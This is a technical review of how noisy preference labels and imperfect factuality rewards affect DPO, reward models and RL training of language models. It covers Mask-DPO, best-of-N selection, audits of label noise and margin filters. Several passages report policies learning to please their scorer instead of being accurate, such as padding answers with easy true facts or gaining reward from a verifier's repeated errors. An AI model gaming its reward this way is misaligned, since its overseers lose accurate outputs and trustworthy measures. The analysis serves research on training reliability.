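$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)\big].$$

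In the example, 14 of the 20 sentences remain in the loss, all of them pushed the right way.

The masked sentences stay in the context, though, so training still teaches the policy to write correct sentences after false ones. That matters when a sentence such as "This is why old panes are thicker at the bottom" depends on the claim before it. *PRISM* (2026) accounts for this dependence by giving each sentence a risk score that includes the risk of the sentences it relies on.

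Gu and colleagues tested the method on 177 questions about topics that weren't in the training set. ANAH-v2 graded whole sentences, while FactScore, a separate tool, split each response into small factual claims and checked those.

| Model | Correct sentences | False sentences | Correct by ANAH-v2 (%) | Correct by FactScore (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2 | 19.4 |
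| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Plain DPO more than halved the number of false sentences but didn't add any correct ones. Masking seems to have both reduced false sentences and added correct ones. However, ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the policy may have learned to write sentences that ANAH-v2 labels as correct. Measured by FactScore, masking improves on plain DPO by only 2.1 points rather than 9.1, and the number of correct facts per response is almost the same as before training (5.90 against 5.95).

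Sentences without facts may explain some of the difference. Because they count as correct, the masked loss raises their probability in chosen responses but never lowers it in rejected ones, whereas plain DPO does both. The paper's example about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, fits this explanation. The model's answer ends with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!" after training, but not before.

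Some of the gain might also come from masking itself. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports better results from leaving common tokens out of the DPO score, a method that uses no information about what is true. Gu and colleagues don't report a run that masks the same number of sentences at random, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the factuality labels.

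### Fewer facts and fewer errors

The team also asked for biographies of 183 people, a task the training data didn't cover. In the table below, FactTune is plain DPO on the same Llama model, using pairs selected by their FactScore results. The counts are averages per biography, and the last column is the figure FactScore computes, which isn't simply the ratio of the two counts.

| Model | Correct facts | False facts | Factual share (%) |
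| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| FactTune | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5 |

Mask-DPO brought the share of the small model's claims that were correct close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the small model stated only about half as many correct facts. It made 43% fewer claims than before training. Dropping claims at random would have left only about 9.5 correct facts, so the small model learned to drop false claims more often than true ones, but there is no sign that it learned to state more true ones.

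Training removed 16.3 false facts and 4.7 true ones per biography. This is an improvement if a false fact does more than 0.29 times as much harm as a true one does good, which most readers would presumably accept. The case for Mask-DPO over FactTune is weaker, because Mask-DPO produced nearly a quarter fewer correct facts and its factual share was only 1.4 points higher.

### How well scorers judge single sentences

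All this depends on correct labels for the sentences. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a reward model to label sentences in answers to queries from Tencent's search engine. Human annotators marked whether each sentence matched the documents supplied with the query, and a different annotator then judged whether it was true. The two judgements can differ. If a document gives 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*, a model might write that Orwell wrote it in 1949, though he actually wrote it in 1948. The "thinking-supervised" reward model learns to judge whether a sentence matches the documents, write out a reason, and then judge whether the sentence is true.

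The dataset has 93,322 sentences from 8,648 answers, and 86.86% of the sentences are correct. One passage in the paper applies this percentage to answers, but the data table shows that it refers to sentences. In the test portion, 87.86% of sentences are correct, so a scorer that calls every sentence correct would reach that accuracy without finding any errors.

Ma and colleagues therefore focus on the F1 score for false sentences. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall, the share of false sentences that the scorer flags. A scorer that marked every sentence correct would get an F1 of 0.935 for correct sentences, higher than any of the five reward models in the comparison, but 0 for false sentences. On false sentences, a scorer that flagged everything would get 0.22, an ordinary reward model trained on whole answers got 0.26, and the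 best thinking-supervised version got 0.34.

Combined with that version's other scores, 0.34 implies that it catches about 30% of the false sentences and that about 59% of the sentences it flags as false are true. Because of the imbalance, reinforcement learning that rewarded all correct verdicts equally also made the model worse at finding false sentences, until the team added a bonus for catching them.

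Even labels this poor might be useful for masking. If the same error rates applied to the example with 8 and 4 true sentences, the masked loss would push about 9.3 sentences the right way and 1.6 the wrong way, so the share pushed the wrong way would fall from 30% to 15%. But it would push down only 1.8 of the 6 false sentences in the rejected response. These figures assume that the pair is still ranked correctly, but the ranking would depend on the same unreliable labels.

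*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, with an LLM judge that was 92–94% accurate on 500 small factual claims. But as the Tencent data shows, accuracy means little without knowing what share of the claims were true.

It also matters which claims a judge gets wrong. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. In the window-pane case, such a judge would be more likely to misjudge the claim about whether glass flows than a side remark about medieval glaziers. If the judge accepts the same false claim every time, training can raise the policy's reward while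 making the policy less accurate, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes.

### Giving each claim its own credit

A single sentence can also mix true and false claims, as in "Old panes are uneven because glass flows." *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the words that state each claim. GPT-4o splits the policy's reasoning into claims and marks the words that state each one. A smaller verifier compares each claim with reference text and gives it a score $r$ between −1 (contradicted) and 1 (supported).

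Since the verifier makes mistakes, the method also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verifier probably wasn't using the evidence, so the verdict gets a weight $w$ closer to 0. If the score changes a lot, $w$ is closer to 1. The credit for the claim's words is

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|,$$

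where $A$ is the advantage that GRPO would give to the whole response. Suppose a response did well, with $A = 1$, but contains a claim with $r = -0.8$. At $w = 0.9$, the credit is −0.62, so training makes the claim less likely while reinforcing the text around it. At $w = 0.2$, the credit is 0.64, and the claim is treated much like the rest of the response.

Qwen2.5-3B trained this way averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests, compared with 23.2 for GRPO with rewards only for the answer and its format. Giving every word in a sentence the same credit lowered the average to 24.4, and so did giving every verdict full weight. Varying the credit between words and the weight between verdicts both seem to help, but a one-point difference on a small model is modest evidence. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector that marks individual hallucinated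 tokens and could in principle make credit more precise by supplying a reward for each token.

A reward model can learn to score sentences without sentence labels. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) trains one on preferences between whole responses. It scores each sentence by the change in the model's output from the start of the sentence to the end, then combines the scores into one number for the Bradley–Terry loss. This beat a standard reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench. But the training data only includes which response people preferred, so a false sentence that people like can still score well.

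### True but irrelevant

Rewarding true claims also encourages the policy to state things that are easy to get right. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, with a disclaimer that details weren't readily available, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

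The team, at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and a reward that adds up three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the response to a reference}].$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the response, and $F$ is how many of them VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, finds support for on the web. The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as weights. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

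| Training | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per response | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| DPO on pairs chosen for precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The version with the best factual scores had the lowest win rate because it padded its answers with general truths. Adding the relevance term reduced precision only slightly and raised the win rate above 50%, but it also makes the reward depend on an LLM judge and its biases.

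When Ma and colleagues rewarded only correct sentences, the number of fully correct answers on 94 difficult queries rose from 48 to 50. Adding a preference reward model, meant to capture usefulness, raised it to 59. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards answers for covering the points in a rubric written for each question.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) charge the policy a fixed price for every claim. If $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reward for a response with $N$ claims is

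$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon),$$

or −1 if the response fails a check for format, relevance, verifiability or consistency with its own reasoning. A claim that has probability $p$ of being true adds $p - \epsilon$ on average. At their setting of $\epsilon = 0.6$, the policy therefore gains from including a claim only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. At $\epsilon = 1$, true claims earn nothing and false ones cost a full point, so the safest answer is a very short one, and recall did fall at that setting.

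Their full method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, but very little of that gain came from the reward. Accuracy had already reached 64.7% after an earlier stage, which used DPO to teach the model to state a suitable confidence for each claim. The reward is also still one total per response, as in the work by Chen and colleagues, so it affects true and false claims in the same response alike.

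### What the labels cost

Checking a long answer by hand costs about $4, according to an earlier estimate that Chen and colleagues cite. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel, but they needed eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end GPUs.

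*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the policy for covering the base model's existing knowledge and staying within it, without searching for evidence during training. This takes far fewer resources, but like DeepSeek's self-grading, it can reward errors the model has already learned.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict which of Gemma 3 12B's claims are false. The labels for training the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When a probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it, and further probes score the retraction or correction. Computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with search instead of the probes.

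In testing, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, relies on inserting corrections while the model writes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without these corrections, the trained policy hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims doesn't explain this smaller reduction.

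## How scoring errors turn into wrong preference labels

Checking single claims takes a lot of work, so most preference data is made with a simpler method. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is labeled as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that five responses per prompt are enough for a significant gain. The standard pipeline in *BEACON* (2025) samples 16 and drops a prompt only if all 16 get the same score. If all 16 answers to the window-pane question tell the false flowing-glass story in different words and get different scores, one of them will still enter the dataset as the chosen response.

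### Picking the top score also picks error

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. This scorer ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. (Its score gaps have a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$ with the true quality gaps, and the chance that both have the same sign is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(1/\sqrt2)/\pi$.)

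The best of 16 responses will score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only 1.25 points above average. The other 1.25 points are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule, which is that selection divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the average overestimate:

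$$\sigma_e\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;m_N, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws.

The same thing happens with the lowest-scoring response, which is on average 1.25 points worse than the mean response and underrated by another 1.25. The true gap between the chosen and rejected responses is therefore 2.5 points on average, so the label is rarely wrong. The table shows how this changes with the number of samples.

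| Responses sampled | Wrong labels (%) | Chosen response's score, above average | Part of that lead that is error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Wrong labels become steadily less common, but the chosen responses are increasingly the ones that the scorer overrates most. This matters mainly because reward models' errors have patterns. Errors without a pattern would favor different kinds of responses on different prompts. But if the scorer overrates confident wording, for example, the chosen responses will tend to sound more confident than the rejected ones across the dataset, even where every label is correct, and DPO will train the policy on that difference too.

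Scoring errors are larger on hard questions, so more of the preference labels are wrong. If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2 points, the scorer ranks only 65% of random pairs correctly. Pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored of 16 responses then gives about 11% wrong labels, and 80% of the chosen response's lead in score is error.

### When more samples make the labels worse

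The table assumes normally distributed errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which that assumption fails. A prompt has three possible responses. A good one (quality 0.9, score 0.62) and a mediocre one (quality 0.6, score 0.48) each appear 49% of the time. A bad one (quality 0.4, score 0.64) appears 2% of the time and has a feature that the scorer overvalues.

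If a developer draws two different responses, the scorer ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. Drawing more samples raises the share of wrong labels here, because a rare, badly overrated response has more chances to appear, and whenever it appears it becomes the chosen one. It appears at least once for 28% of such prompts with 16 samples, and for 73% with 64.

Whether picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses keeps working as $N$ grows depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if errors are normal and independent of quality, the pick keeps getting better. If very large errors are moderately more common than in a normal distribution, as in a Laplace distribution, the pick's quality levels off somewhere above average. If they are much more common, an extreme score is eventually almost unrelated to quality,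 and the pick's quality falls back to average. Even normal errors can push it below average if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones. In one simulation where extra samples made the pick worse, the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Results on real data are more reassuring. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on the correctness half of PPE, with 32 responses to each prompt. A larger $N$ rarely reduced correctness, and did so only in code generation. These tests sampled at most 32 responses and used questions with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended questions.

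Xiao and colleagues trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring sampled responses. Raising the number of samples from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve results on AlpacaEval, and for some models the results got worse.

The team then tried 21 ways of choosing pairs from 200 responses. The best results generally came from a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean score, rather than the lowest-scoring one. The chosen response could still come from the top. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the rejected response in this way raised the length-controlled win rate by about 3 points, to 48.18%.

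So overrated chosen responses don't seem to explain this result. The lowest-scoring response may be so bad that the policy learns little from telling it apart from the chosen one. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. Their final method uses the highest-scoring of $n$ responses as chosen and the lowest-scoring of a random five as rejected.

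### Random and instance-dependent noise

A wrong label can do very different amounts of damage depending on where it falls. With random label noise, labels are wrong at the same rate whatever the prompt and responses are. If a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, and people would truly prefer response A with probability $p$, the data shows them preferring it with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

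If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, $\tilde p$ is 0.68. The best-fitting score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but still favours A. As long as $e$ is below one half, random noise weakens the preference without reversing it, and more data makes up for the weaker signal. If $e$ is exactly one half, the labels carry no information about which response is preferred.

With instance-dependent noise, the noise rate varies between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but gives each pair its own $e$, which can be above one half for some pairs even when the average is low.

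If 80% of the prompts in a dataset are easy and have 5% wrong labels, while the other 20% are hard and have 60% wrong labels, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. If these errors were spread evenly, and one response to each prompt were clearly better, the best-fitting score gap would be 1.66 in favour of the better response on every prompt. With the actual split, the gap is 2.94 on the easy prompts and −0.41 on the hard ones. A reward model that can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones will therefore learn to score the worse response higher on the hard ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the worse response by nearly 60. Collecting more data from the same source only makes the reversed preference more certain.

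An error rate of 60% is plausible. The reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained misranked 64% of RM-Bench pairs in which style favoured the wrong response.

A reward model gives the same pair of responses the same scores every time, so its labels are never strictly random. The label for any one pair is either right or wrong, and the error rate describes a group of similar pairs. It matters whether the errors are spread thinly over all kinds of prompts or concentrated in a few.

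### How much noise public datasets contain

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, open-source software that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. The paper then proposes SelectiveRM, a training method for noisy labels.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong (%) |
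| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0 |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4 |

The spread is wide, and some of it probably comes from the method. Pan and colleagues treat preference learning as classifying single responses as good or bad. That suits the last three datasets, where each response has a rating, but SHP and HH-RLHF mainly record which of two responses was preferred. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one counts as rejected, and a classifier that sees it alone may well label it good. Cleanlab would then flag a correct comparison as noise. The paper hardly explains how they applied Cleanlab to these two datasets, so 39% and 48% are better read as signs of labeling problems than as error rates.

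In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with scores from eight reward models that ranked near the top of the first RewardBench. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. All eight agreed with the label on 37.1% of pairs.

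Three annotators then looked at 40 pairs from each level of agreement between the reward models and the original labels. In one pair where no reward model agreed with the label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggested asking the dog, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys. Of the pairs where no reward model agreed with the label and the annotators also disagreed with it, 64% were plain labelling mistakes.

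In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the rejected response, even though each model had been trained to score the chosen response higher. In the example they give where the scores conflict most clearly with the label, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the chosen response is "That's a tough one."

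The 25% here and the 26% from the eight-model committee measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that one confirms the other. Many of the pairs in both groups are close calls, so calling a label "wrong" may not mean much for them.

### What these audits miss

These audits compare labels with a model's judgement, so they can find a wrong label only if the model judges that pair correctly. If an auditor trains a model on the earlier dataset, with 80% easy and 20% hard prompts, the model learns the right preference on the easy prompts and the reversed one on the hard prompts. It then flags the 5% of easy labels that are wrong and the 40% of hard labels that are right.

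The audit flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% of the labels. That is below the 16% that are actually wrong, but close enough to look plausible. But two thirds of the flagged labels are correct, and the audit misses every wrong label on a hard prompt.

Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal these errors if the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. A perfect reward model would agree with 84% of the test labels and the one with the reversed preferences would agree with 88%, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick the worse one.

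Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may miss noise that imitates a systematic pattern. Their noise estimates may miss it too. For example, a language model labelled UltraFeedback, and if it made the same mistake every time, its labels would still be easy to predict. A low flag rate on that dataset therefore shows that the labels are predictable, but they could still be wrong.

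Using an outside model for the audit helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses in HH-RLHF four times. They kept a pair if GPT-4 gave the same verdict at least three times, and removed ties and toxic, repetitive or empty examples. They then treated GPT-4's verdict as the right answer. The ten reward models they tested scored between 46.3% and 80.2% on the cleaned mixed test set. Some of those models are plainly poor, but the test would also favour a reward model that shares GPT-4's mistakes.

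A committee has the same limitation. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging their scores makes the result much steadier, so the committee looks more reliable while staying almost as biased as one member. Yeh and colleagues don't report how strongly their eight models' errors were correlated, but they note that such models are typically trained on datasets like UltraFeedback.

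### People as a source of wrong labels

Human labels are noisy in a different way. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, compared with 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If both groups were equally reliable and every pair of responses equally difficult, 63% agreement would mean that each person sided with the majority view about 75% of the time.

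Some of this disagreement comes from differences in judgement rather than error. When Yeh and colleagues studied groups of pairs on which their own annotators often disagreed, they attributed only 2% of the cases to mislabelling. The main causes were different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depend on taste (28%). Preference pairs add to the problem because one response has to be marked as the winner, even when both are bad. Yeh and colleagues let their annotators answer that both were bad, and they often did for the harmlessness data.

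Slips of attention are close to random noise, so a majority vote reduces the errors they cause. If three people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. Adding more votes doesn't correct a misconception that all the labellers share. If they all believe that glass flows, they will all choose the same wrong answer to the window-pane question, and their agreement will make the label look trustworthy.

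Confident wording may cause this kind of shared error. A labeller who can't check a claim in the time available has to judge it by how it sounds, and a plain statement sounds better informed than a hedged one. This would explain why the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging so heavily. But those penalties could also come from the base models or from labels made by language models, and none of the audits above tested whether people mistake confidence for accuracy.

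So a human-labelled dataset with 25% wrong labels could be better for training than a model-labelled one with 10%, if the human errors are mostly scattered slips and the model's errors are concentrated on hard questions. The noise estimates above don't show whether this is the case, because they give only the share of labels that are wrong.

### Reward margins as a filter

One popular way to reduce noise is to keep only pairs with a large reward margin, which is the gap between the two scores. In the model with equal variances, if a developer ranks random pairs by margin and keeps the top fraction $f$, the share of wrong labels among them is exactly $f/4$. Keeping every pair gives 25% wrong labels, and keeping the top 40% gives 10%.

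The margin between a reward model's scores for two responses can help identify doubtful preference labels. Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF validation pairs by how much higher their ten reward models scored the human-chosen response than the rejected one, then had GPT-4 label the pairs again. GPT-4's label matched the human label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins, where the reward models scored the rejected response much higher.

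The team's conference paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), shows what each part of the data contributes. New reward models trained only on pairs from the bottom 20% did worse than chance on the validation set. Training on the next 20% gave almost no benefit, while the rest helped. But the top 10% was not the most useful part. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests that the easiest pairs encourage overfitting.

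These margins were used to check human labels. When the reward model also makes the labels, its margin can't be used to detect its own confident mistakes. In a wrongly labelled pair, the chosen response is actually worse, so the model's error must be larger than the margin. Requiring a larger margin therefore leaves fewer wrong labels, but those that remain come from the model's largest errors.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair from a widely used dataset in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The policy favored the correct answer by 5.5 points, on a scale based on the per-token probability it assigns to each response. A filter that selects pairs where the policy has the most to learn from the reward model would add the two gaps and give this pair a score of 11.7,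 nearly seven times the average.

Their alternative subtracts the size of the policy's margin from the size of the reward model's:

$$M = |\Delta_{\mathrm{RM}}| - |\Delta_{\mathrm{policy}}|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The wrong pair now gets 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest $M$ beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for a Llama and a Gemma model. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels of the selected pairs more often than with those chosen by adding the gaps.

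The rule favours pairs where the reward model is confident and the policy is not. It removes the example above, because the policy's preference was strong and correct. When the policy can't answer a question, its margin will tend to be small, so a confident error by the reward model will pass the filter. These are often the hard questions on which reward models are least accurate.

### When one model's labels train the next scorer

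Many reward models now learn from labels that another model made, and developers then use their scores to label new data. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and developers trained reward models on datasets like it. ArmoRM, a well-known reward model, was one of the eight that Yeh and colleagues used to question human labels. It also labelled the preference pairs in the main experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

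Yeh and colleagues then cleaned HH-RLHF automatically. A Llama model trained on the cleaned data matched or beat one trained on the original in 77% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. The cleaning may well have improved the data, since answers like the one about asking the dog are easy to recognise as bad. But if GPT-4 and the models trained on its ratings share an error, the cleaned data would score better in this evaluation for containing it.

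Selecting changes by their measured effect makes progress in self-improvement loops look better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The change still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured effect is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so a real loss appears as a gain about half its size.

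The dataset with easy and hard prompts shows how errors could build up. At the start, 16% of its labels are wrong. Suppose that a new scorer learns the majority preference in each group perfectly and then relabels the data. It corrects every error on the easy prompts but mislabels every hard prompt, so 20% of the new labels are wrong. The first audit flagged 12% of the labels, but an audit by a model trained on the new labels would flag none, because they are perfectly consistent within each group. Real scorers don't fit their labels this cleanly, and an independent source, such as unit tests or experts with time to check, could still correct the labels on the hard prompts.

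## What training does with wrong labels and wrong rewards

When wrong labels are concentrated on hard prompts, as in the last section's example, a reward model learns the reversed preference there. The effect of an error on the policy depends on the training method. In DPO, a wrong label causes the largest update when the policy already favors the response labeled as worse. A wrong score in reinforcement learning matters mainly if the policy often writes the response that received it.

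### The weight of one wrong label in DPO

The margin $m$ of a preference pair is the DPO score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ has slope $-(1-\sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m)$, so training on the pair raises its margin with weight $\sigma(-m)$, the same factor as in the DPO gradient. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. If, after some training, the policy's score for the better response is 2 higher than for the worse one, a correctly labelled pair has $m = 2$ and weight 0.12, while a wrongly labelled pair has $m = -2$ and weight 0.88, which is 7.4 times as much.

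In a large group of similar pairs with a fraction $e$ of wrong labels, the two pulls cancel when

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) = e\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m = \log\frac{1-e}{e},$$

where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the better response. About 12% wrong labels are enough to halt progress at a margin of 2. With 5% the margin stops at 2.9, with 25% at 1.1, and with 40% at 0.4.

A margin that stops at 2 still reflects a large change. At $\beta = 0.1$, it means that training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 485 million. Probabilities of whole responses are tiny and can differ by factors this large. But the margin only measures change from the reference model, so if that model favoured the worse response by a larger factor, the policy still favours it.

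The calculation also treats the pairs as interchangeable. A policy with billions of parameters can also learn individual pairs, particularly over several passes through the data. Each mislabelled pair then keeps its high weight until the policy learns the wrong preference for it.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, derive the same weight for reward-model training, with the gap between the two responses' scores in place of $m$. A reward model fitted to the same labels should therefore stall at the same point. Neither weight depends on how likely the policy is to write either response, so a mislabelled pair isn't down-weighted for coming from another model.

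### How much random noise DPO tolerates

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a bound for DPO and two related losses. They picture the model's internal state for each prompt as a point on a sphere with $d$ dimensions. The points form two clusters, and the right answer is one token for the first cluster and a different token for the second. Each of the $N$ training labels is flipped independently with probability $e$, and training stops after a limited number of steps. Let $\gamma$ measure how tight the clusters are. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and

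$$e \;\le\; \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big),$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants. The noise rate doesn't appear in the second formula. Below the threshold, random noise hardly matters, and more data moves the threshold closer to one half. The price is in the amount of data, which has to grow at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2)$, ignoring logarithms. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels takes about 16 times as many pairs.

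This fits the stalling calculation. Noise limits how large the margin gets, while the bound only concerns its sign.

Im and Li checked the pattern by flipping labels in Anthropic's test sets for model behaviours. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy held up under more label noise on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's internal states for the two groups of prompts are further apart in the first set. A smaller Llama model separated the groups less well in both sets and tolerated less noise, so a dataset that is clean enough for one model can be too noisy for another.

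The most important assumption for reward models is that flips are independent of the prompt. Im and Li suggest that the theorem also covers noise rates that vary between samples if $e$ is replaced by the average rate. That can only work if the rate is unrelated to the prompt's position on the sphere. The example with easy and hard prompts breaks that condition. Its average error rate is 16%, far below one half, yet a policy could still learn the wrong preference on every hard prompt.

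### Which wrong rewards matter in reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which responses gain or lose probability when some scores are wrong. Their theory covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses. It uses a linear softmax policy, in which each response $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a logit $\phi(y)\cdot\theta$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(\phi(y)\cdot\theta)$. The theory also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

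Let $V$ be the policy's average reward and $A(y) = r(y) - V$ the advantage of a response. During training, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(y).$$

The sum is the effect of training on other responses with similar features. If all feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the sum is zero and only $\pi(y)A(y)$ is left.

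Both factors in that product can make an error harmless. A response that scores below the policy's average has a negative advantage, so training pushes it down whether its score is slightly or badly wrong. Swapping two poor responses in the ranking therefore does little. (The exception is when the response with the wrongly low score is the best one available.)

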